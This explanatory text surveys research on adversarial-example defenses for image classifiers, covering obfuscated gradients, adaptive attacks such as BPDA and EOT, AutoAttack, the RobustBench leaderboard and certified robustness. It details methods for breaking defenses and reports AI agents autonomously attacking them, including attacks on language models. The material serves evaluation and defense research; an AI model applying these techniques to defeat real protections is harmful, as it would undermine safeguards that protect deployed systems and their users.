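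Their own results contained the second warning sign. They had also tested the adversarially trained network on examples transferred from a standard adversarially trained model, which reduced its accuracy to 67%. Their white-box attack left accuracy 13 percentage points higher, even though it used full access to the network and the transfer attack used none. A white-box attacker could also have used the transferred examples, so the network's true accuracy under white-box attack could not be above 67%.

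To attack the encoding with BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced its jumps with ramps:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For a pixel of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these up to whole numbers restores 1111110000. Their paper rounds them down, which would produce ten zeros and must be a slip. Before rounding, the first six numbers rise steadily with the pixel's brightness, so a gradient can pass through them. The forward pass still uses the real encoding.

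The substitute is crude because it has no slope at the seventh entry, the next one to change if the pixel gets brighter. But a BPDA gradient generally only has to be roughly right, because the attack takes many steps and the errors tend to average out. BPDA reduced the accuracy of the network with the encoding alone to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to zero at ε = 0.031, so the encoding by itself had added no measurable robustness.

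For the adversarially trained network, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% accuracy figure using LS-PGA, then lowered accuracy to 30% with their own attack. The MIT network, which used ordinary pixels and plain PGD training, kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. Thermometer encoding had made adversarial training less effective. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the use of LS-PGA in training, which made the network robust to LS-PGA itself but was too weak to make it robust to stronger attacks.

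### The nine ICLR defenses

Thermometer encoding was one of thirteen defenses in papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Athalye and colleagues examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The table compares the designers' results with what remained after the new attacks. A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Data and budget | Designers' result | Accuracy left |
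|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% (80% with adversarial training) | 0% (30%) |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ2 equal to 1% of the image's own | Over 60% | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | No successful attacks | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
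| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST, ℓ2 about 4 | 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues reported breaking six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially. The designers had not neglected testing in general, since Athalye and colleagues estimated that most of the papers devoted about half their space to evaluation.

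Both defenses that withstood the attacks are forms of adversarial training. Neither adds a step that blocks or scrambles gradients, so an attack can still use them to increase the loss, but the changes it finds are less harmful. The MIT group's evaluation showed none of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. However, Athalye and colleagues noted that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

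Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, also trains on examples made against an earlier network, and pushes the logits for clean and attacked images closer together. Its claims held up mainly because they were so modest. Na and colleagues had tested it properly, with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget where the MIT network keeps over 70%. A paper could survive the study with a weak defense, as long as its reported numbers were sound.

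### Objections from the designers and others

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the defenses' designers, and two of the replies appear in footnotes to their paper. Guo and colleagues replied that their defense might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how the quilting worked. They had credited their results partly to randomness that the attacker could not see. This is a reasonable claim about a weaker attacker, but it doesn't support the claim of white-box robustness.

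Ma and colleagues objected that they had never meant LID as a defense, only as a way to study the properties of adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged this in the paper. They tested LID anyway because readers would wonder whether it could serve as a defense, and because Ma and colleagues had argued that the detector was hard to evade. The result also matters for LID's original purpose. If high-confidence adversarial examples have normal scores, an unusual score may be a by-product of particular attacks rather than a property of adversarial examples in general.

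In their talk, Athalye and colleagues also answered some more general complaints. One was that they had broken the parts of a combined defense separately but never together. They conceded this, but replied that several weak defenses seldom add up to a strong one unless there is a reason to think they cover each other's weaknesses. Another was that they had not usually tried adding adversarial training to the defenses they broke. In some cases where they did, as with thermometer encoding, the combination was worse than adversarial training alone, and combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no improvement over adversarial training alone.

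Athalye and colleagues may also have made errors in rebuilding the defenses, because only four of the designs they studied came with complete source code. For PixelDefend, they used a newer image model than the original because a trained copy was available. To limit the risk of errors, they reproduced each defense's published result with the original, weaker attack before running their own. They acknowledged that mistakes might remain and released all their code so that others could check. That summer, the work won a best paper award at ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

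### What passing the five signs proves

Designers of later defenses began to check their defenses for the five signs, and some treated the absence of these signs as proof that the robustness was real. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) at ETH Zurich and KU Leuven cite eight papers as part of this trend. They then look for a defense that shows none of the five signs but still depends on obfuscated gradients.

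Popovic and colleagues found obfuscated gradients in parametric noise injection, a 2019 method that adds random noise inside a network and learns how strong the noise should be. Its designers say it shows none of the five signs of obfuscated gradients. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet, then attacked them with changes of up to 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the network without noise was 50.94% accurate and one of the noisy versions was 60.60% accurate. When they added EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 draws, that noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.50%. They tested 16 noisy networks, including some based on transformers, and in every case PGD with EOT brought accuracy below that of the same network without noise.

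The signs probably didn't reveal this because the noise weakened the attack without stopping it. Against the noisy network above, ordinary PGD still behaved like a working attack: it lowered accuracy from 82.02% to 60.60%, while FGSM only lowered it to 71.24%. Four of the five signs compare one attack with another or with a known answer, and these comparisons can all look normal when an attack is only ten or fifteen percentage points too weak.

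Popovic and colleagues did not report repeating all five tests on their own networks, and relied on the designers' finding that the defense passes them. Even so, the defense's ten-point gain turned into a six-point loss when the attacker averaged out the noise, which is hard to explain without obfuscated gradients.

The criticism applies more to how people used the list than to the list itself. Athalye and colleagues had written that the signs might not cover every case, and claimed only that every gradient-obfuscating defense they knew of showed at least one. A sign is strong evidence that an attack has missed the true worst case, but the absence of signs does not prove that a defense is robust, because every attack in the comparison may have missed it. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT to the tests for randomized defenses, and warned that the tests would still miss some cases.

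## Designing an attack for each new defense

The five warning signs can show that an attack is too weak, but not how to build a stronger one. A stronger attack has to be adaptive, meaning that a researcher designs it after the defense is fixed and with full knowledge of how the defense works.

An attack can be much more effective when the attacker knows the defense. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers defenses for AI agents that look at web shops as images. With JPEG compression as the defense, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

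Running many well-known attacks with their usual settings is not an adaptive evaluation. Pang and colleagues trained several networks together to disagree about the wrong labels, hoping to make adversarial examples harder to find. They tested the combined networks with many attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, each limited to ten steps. They reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01.

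In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues changed the settings of the same attack. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and trying each image three times reduced it to 7%. For the remaining images they switched to an attack from Tübingen, which starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the boundary between labels toward the original. A few repetitions of this attack reduced accuracy to zero.

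Reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense isn't enough to test a new one. Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. For example, rounding a network's logits to the sixth decimal place hardly ever changes its answers but makes every gradient zero. An attacker who knows about the rounding can still estimate the gradient by comparing the outputs for slightly different images.

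### Thirteen published defenses

The four researchers were Florian Tramèr at Stanford, Carlini at Google, Wieland Brendel at Tübingen and Mądry at MIT. They chose thirteen defenses that had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. Each defense had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the group kept only one. Twelve of the thirteen classified images and one transcribed speech. The group reported on every defense it had initially selected, so it left out none that held up. But it didn't choose them at random, so its results can't be used to estimate how often published defenses fail.

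By this time most designers were at least trying to break their own work. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures come from three small studies, of ten, nine and thirteen defenses, which selected the defenses in different ways. "Nearly all" meant ten of thirteen, according to Carlini's *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020). Code had also become easier to get, and the designers of all thirteen defenses either published their code or supplied it on request.

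Earlier attack papers had usually shown only the finished attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this had led designers to copy attacks without learning how to develop them, so they described their work on each defense from the first reading on, including failed attempts. They first checked each defense's paper and code for reasons the original tests might have missed something. They then chose a loss function and a way to optimize it, and revised both as they learned from each attempt.

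They circumvented all thirteen defenses. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply. The table shows seven of the defenses, with accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm at ε of about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where ε = 0.01.

| Defense | Method | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
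| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 13.1% (50.0% with adversarial training) | 0% (0.16%) |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to map each class to its own fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each sort the labels into two groups differently | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains networks to disagree about the wrong labels | 48% | 0% |
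| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images and averages the results | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% (50% with adversarial training) | 15% (32%) |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each class | 30% or 55%, depending on the version | 11% or 37% |

Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy only because it used an adversarially trained network, which was 42.5% accurate without the blending. Tramèr and colleagues could not get the accuracy of ME-Net's ordinarily trained network below 10%, even after removing the reconstruction step. They thought training on damaged images might make a network somewhat more robust.

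Carlini had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved since 2018, but most of the new ones still failed by making gradient descent difficult, even though their designers had argued at length that the defenses didn't do this. Carlini gave three reasons. Testing a defense well is hard, especially for people without a security background. Each of the big conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses, so some went to reviewers who couldn't judge the tests. And designers who have spent six months on a defense have little reason to attack it seriously, because if they break it they have nothing to publish.

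### Simple attacks and six recurring themes

The group's rule was to keep each attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, and to add something only after a simpler attack had failed. It is fairly easy to find out why a simple attack failed, because there are fewer possible reasons than with a complicated one.

Hu and colleagues designed a detector that rejects an image if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if an attack on the image needs too many steps to change its label. Adversarial examples close to the boundary between labels tend to fail the noise test, and confidently misclassified ones need too many steps. Hu and colleagues attacked their own detector by adding up four loss terms, but Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first would outweigh the others. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make a confidently misclassified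 image, then used binary search to find a blend of that image and the original that passed both tests. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero with no detections.

Six more specific themes recur across the thirteen attacks:

1. Attack the whole defense. Bafna and colleagues compressed each image before classifying it, and claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack through both the compression and the network, it needed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as with no defense.
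2. Find the parts that matter. Li and colleagues combined four terms into a score for each label, but only one term differed much between labels, and attacking it alone brought accuracy below 5%.
3. Choose an objective that makes the attack easier. A detector by Roth and colleagues looked for logits that reacted unusually to noise. Giving each adversarial image the logits of an ordinary image from another class cut the detection rate from 71% to 17%, and averaging over the noise with EOT cut it to zero.
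4. Use a loss that measures success. Yin and colleagues, who designed asymmetrical adversarial training, tested it by raising scores that often had no effect on its decision.
5. Try different ways of optimizing the loss. The last few images in the test of ensemble diversity resisted PGD but not the attack from Tübingen.
6. Use a strong attack for adversarial training. ME-Net with adversarial training was 32% accurate, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40%.

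### Consistent loss functions

A loss function is consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, such as cross-entropy, the defense may still classify an image correctly even when the optimizer has found the highest possible loss. With gradient masking, by contrast, the optimizer fails to find the highest loss.

One version of Yin and colleagues' defense has a detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Their attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the image shows a cat and there are only two permitted changes:

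| Change | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score | Highest wrong score | Lead of dog over cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 | Cat |
| A | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | −1 | Cat |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +1 | Dog |

An optimizer that perfectly maximizes the highest score among the wrong classes picks A, and the attack fails. If it instead maximizes the dog score minus the cat score, it picks B, and the attack succeeds.

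Tramèr and colleagues therefore targeted one wrong label at a time. They raised the score of that label's detector relative to the others until it was the highest, then raised it further, because the defense also rejects images whose highest score is too low. Trying all nine wrong labels for each image reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

Before working on this defense, the attackers had thought that its designers had done everything right and that it would hold. They couldn't prove that 37% was its true accuracy under attack, but doubling the number of PGD steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, and nothing in the design suggested masked gradients.

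### Breaking k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao and colleagues designed their k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) defense to obfuscate gradients. It replaces the ReLUs in a network with a function that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, k was a tenth of the layer's size.

Suppose a layer produces the values 0.50, 0.49 and 0.20, and k is 1. The layer passes on 0.50, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 0.51, the layer passes on 0, 0.51 and 0 instead. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this jump, because it is computed as if the first value stays the largest.

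Tramèr and colleagues saw from the paper that Xiao and colleagues had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and had never tried an attack that queries the defended network directly. Xiao and colleagues had instead relied on transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed because even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute the 50% robust accuracy that Xiao and colleagues reported for k-WTA with adversarial training.

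The group first tried PGD with 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved an image a little at a time in a random direction and plotted the network's output. The output stayed almost flat and then jumped, several times within a change of 0.1%. Each gradient was correct only for one tiny plateau, so they hypothesized that an attacker could find a useful direction by estimating the slope over a much wider region.

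For each step of the final attack, they drew 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255, in opposite pairs. If the loss is 2.3 after adding a change and 1.9 after subtracting it, that pair is evidence for moving in the direction of the change. Over thousands of pairs, the random jumps largely cancel and the overall slope remains. The formula in the paper averages gradients, but this must be a slip, since the text describes a black-box attack and averaged gradients would still miss the jumps. The attack took 100 steps, or about two million runs of the network per image.

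Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with standard training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adding k-WTA had therefore removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

### Whether the work can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could evaluate every defense properly. As evidence they cited AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein had tried on four of the same defenses. It only partially broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it can't be applied directly to detectors.

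Part of the work has always been automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on language model defenses, points out that simple algorithms such as PGD break image defenses far more effectively than a person could by hand. But people still had to choose the loss and get around whatever blocked the gradient. The no-free-lunch argument shows that no fixed attack can replace them, but it leaves open whether a program could study each defense and write a new attack for it.

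Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) partly automated the design of adaptive attacks in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that these attacks mostly combine the same building blocks, and wrote a program that searches for the best combination against a given defense. On 10 of 24 defenses, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better.

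Carlini and Tramèr later helped test whether language models could attack defenses on their own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 75 image defenses for AI agents, which are language models that can run code and decide what to do next. The researchers started from 612,495 papers, narrowed these to 211 diverse defenses with public code, and got the defenses from 46 of the papers to run, in 51 versions. The other 24 came from a self-study course that rewrote published defenses in clean, simple code.

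For each defense, the agent gets the source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so Carlini and colleagues gave their agent a plan with four steps:

1. Get the defended model to run.
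2. Make it differentiable.
3. Attack it with FGSM to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend the attack to many steps.

The cost per defense ranged from $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
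| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable, but broke only 11. In the first version of the paper, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had trouble with the part that Tramèr and colleagues had reserved for people. When a defense obfuscated its gradients and the multi-step attack failed, the agent never found the right fix. In one case, an agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which is useless for an attack.

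Agents did break some defenses that experts had once needed considerable thought to defeat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of a k-WTA network from 85% to 2%. The published attack may have been in its training data, although Carlini and colleagues found that even giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much.

Even a perfect attacker would score below 100% on this benchmark, because some of the defenses work. The collection includes several adversarially trained networks, and the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network has kept slightly more than half its normal accuracy under every attack reported against it. The agents' 37% score therefore understates the share of breakable defenses they broke.

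The 2025 results do not refute Tramèr and colleagues' claim, because breaking a third of the real defenses is still far from evaluating any defense reliably. But they weaken it, since overcoming old software and messy code does not require a person. The scores are also more than a year old, and agents have improved since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

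## Reporting and comparing results: checklists, standard attacks and leaderboards

Most readers of a defense paper will never attack the defense themselves, so they have to judge it by what its designers report. Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for these readers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They included each item because they knew of several broken defenses whose flaws it would have revealed.

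### The checklist

The first group of items concerns severe flaws, which can invalidate a paper's claims completely. Designers should:

- state a precise threat model
- attack the complete defense with attacks adapted to it, and check that these do better than any others
- release the code and the trained models
- report accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy)
- check that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks and that a larger budget helps the attacker
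- plot the attack success rate against the budget
- describe the attacks and all their settings

Clean accuracy shows whether a defense makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. If attacks are rare and do little harm, even a small drop may be unacceptable. A detector can hide this drop by rejecting ordinary inputs along with adversarial ones, so its designers should show how clean accuracy changes with the rejection threshold. Bunzel (2026) argues in *VanillaBench* that papers should also report the accuracy of ordinary models. The ten CIFAR-10 models that do best under a standard attack average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%.

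The plot of success against budget shows whether an attack's success rate levels off below 100%, which is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. It also shows whether a comparison depends on the budget. Of the two models compared earlier by their smallest successful changes, one was ahead by 60% to 20% at a budget of 0.031 but would be behind by 0% to 20% at 0.1.

Releasing code and models lets other people find mistakes the designers missed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the same model they tested in their paper and a one-line script that runs the whole defense on an input.

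The second group covers common pitfalls, which can keep designers from noticing that a defense doesn't work. Some of these items apply only to certain defenses:

- use attacks that really differ from one another
- include a gradient-free attack and one that sees only the final label
- try transferring adversarial examples from a similar model
- average over any randomness, and approximate any step that has no gradient
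- show that the attacks have converged, and explore their settings
- compare the results with earlier work
- test rotations, noise and other changes if the defense is supposed to give general robustness

An attack has converged when more steps no longer improve it. The simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defenses have needed a million. Pang and colleagues stopped their PGD attacks after ten steps, and this check might have shown them that they needed more.

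Gradient-free attacks help to catch masked gradients, but they are less useful against randomized defenses, which tend to defeat them too.

When comparing a new defense with earlier work, designers should use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for the earlier defense. If that defense was originally reported to have 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%.

The third group contains special cases, which matter for fewer papers:

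- look for a way to prove robustness
- try random noise
- run both targeted and untargeted attacks
- remove parts of the defense and attack what remains
- test any new attack on defenses already known to be broken
- consider data other than images
- report the worst result for each input

Removing parts of a defense can reveal a faulty attack. If the model still looks robust without the parts meant to protect it, something else is probably stopping the attack.

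Carlini and colleagues warn that the checklist items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and their first item is a warning against following the list mindlessly. A useless defense could probably satisfy every item, and the MIT group's adversarial training did not, although it was one of the strongest defenses known at the time.

### The worst result for each input

Suppose a designer runs two attacks on three images:

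| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The model's robust accuracy is at most 33%, because an attacker who knows the model can run both attacks on every image and use whichever works. Reporting each attack separately makes the model appear 67% accurate.

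Averaging over attacks can be much more misleading. If one attack reduces accuracy to zero and nine weak ones leave it at 90%, the average is 81%. Carlini criticized DEEPSEC, an early benchmark of attacks and defenses, for reporting such averages.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even papers whose designers tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. They thought the main reason was that every available test needed adjusting for each new defense. Their AutoAttack, developed at Tübingen in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

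1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximizes the cross-entropy loss.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again trying nine.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

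Ordinary PGD works well only with a suitable step size. APGD adjusts the step size as it runs, so that it searches widely at first and more finely later. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points that get closer together (steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a 100-step run). It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

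The second attack's loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), prevents a defense from hiding its gradients by inflating its logits, as defensive distillation did. In its basic form, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the three largest logits are 10, 8 and 5, and the first belongs to the correct label, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, but the DLR loss is −200/500, which is still −0.4. On one CIFAR-10 model, by Atzmon and colleagues, APGD left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss.

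AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 30 percentage points in eight cases. The accuracy of Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 defense fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, well below that of the MIT network it had seemed to beat. The remaining model scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its designers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation.

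The four attacks in AutoAttack fail on different defenses. Against k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

Later that year, researchers at Tübingen, Princeton and EPFL in Lausanne launched *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). They noted that more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples already existed, but that it was often unclear which defenses worked. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on outsiders to test the defenses it listed, and too few did.

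RobustBench fixes the budget for each dataset and norm, for example 8/255 under ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its organizers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures. They also restrict which models can enter, with three rules that roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients:

- The model's gradients must not generally be zero, because BPDA is hard to standardize and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker.
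- The model must always give the same output for the same input. If the answer varies between runs, robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- The model must not run an optimization to classify an input, because attackers usually have to design a special loss for such defenses by hand.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these rules could bias the leaderboard and said they would relax them if reliable standard tests became available. They preferred reporting dependable figures for some defenses to reporting inflated figures for all. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model in a separate column, and flags entries where AutoAttack may be unreliable.

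### The CIFAR-10 record

The best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the original MIT network, which ranks 79th. The table shows some of the leading entries on RobustBench over the years, using the lowest accuracy known for each:

| Year | Main features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training at MIT | 87.14% | 44.04% |
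| 2019 | Extra unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a much larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images and a redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a still deeper network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, still trained on images attacked with PGD, now with ten steps. It first trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, then fitted formulas that predicted the loss from network size, data amount and data quality. According to the formulas, an earlier record holder had used too large a network and too little data. With the same amount of computing, a network less than a third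 as large reached 71.59%, about one point higher. The group then used more computing to set the record.

Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scaling can go much further. Their formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is also roughly their estimate of human accuracy. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

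Some of the remaining errors are due to flaws in the benchmark. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object, including some that clearly showed something else. Without those 727 images, the model's accuracy would be 79.49%. Three raters from the same team are a weak basis for an exact figure, but their results cast doubt on RobustBench's assumption that a change of 8/255 does not change the correct label.

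The record has lasted unusually long. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 defended models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 72.03% accuracy under AutoAttack using only 50 million synthetic images. That is slightly below the record, but the model's clean accuracy is higher, at 95.13%.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.4%, for the record model with a new final stage. This stage compares an image's features with typical features for each class, calculated partly from the other images in the same batch. The paper acknowledges that this design obfuscates gradients and tests the model with a specially designed combination of attacks. The 76.4% figure is weak evidence of a new record until other researchers have attacked the model.

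### Overfitting to a fixed test

A fixed test makes results comparable, but it also gives designers a target. If they keep only the ideas that raise a model's AutoAttack score, some of those ideas will make AutoAttack less effective without making the model more robust, even if nobody intends this.

Three entries on RobustBench suggest that it does happen. In each case, the designers added a component to a strong existing model, and AutoAttack showed an improvement that disappeared under another attack:

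| Added component | Model without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. APGD combined with BPDA exposed its weakness. Adversarial examples transferred from the model without the added component were enough to expose the stable neural ODE. The leaderboard shows a warning flag beside the neural ODE entry but not beside either MeanSparse entry. Errors of two or three points are enough to change the order at the top of the leaderboard. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second, whereas Bunzel, using only AutoAttack scores, calls it the most robust model.

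AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by much more when a defense breaks the entry rules. One such defense, "ensemble everything everywhere", adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. They then lowered it further using techniques that were already known. They attacked a version that combined predictions with a simple average and transferred the resulting images to the real defense, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness, taking more steps and changing the loss reduced it to 11.3%.

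An existing check would also have given a warning. It retrains the model's last layer so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the designers' attack. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

Attackers also make mistakes. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in succession and measured each one's changes from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the total change could be ten times the permitted budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the designers of the defense they were attacking, found the error. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script tests them on the original defense.

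RobustBench's column for the lowest known accuracy draws on both a fixed test and attacks designed for particular models, so it depends on people being willing to design those attacks. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper set out to re-evaluate existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

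## Proving robustness instead of testing it

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy, but a stronger attack could lower that figure, because a failed attack rules out only the changes it tried. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every change within the perturbation budget.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no attack within the budget can change the result. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. In the Stanford paper *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), for example, PGD fooled a digit classifier on 15% of test images, and a proof showed that no attack within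 the budget could fool it on more than 35%.

### Checking every case

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. A small network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

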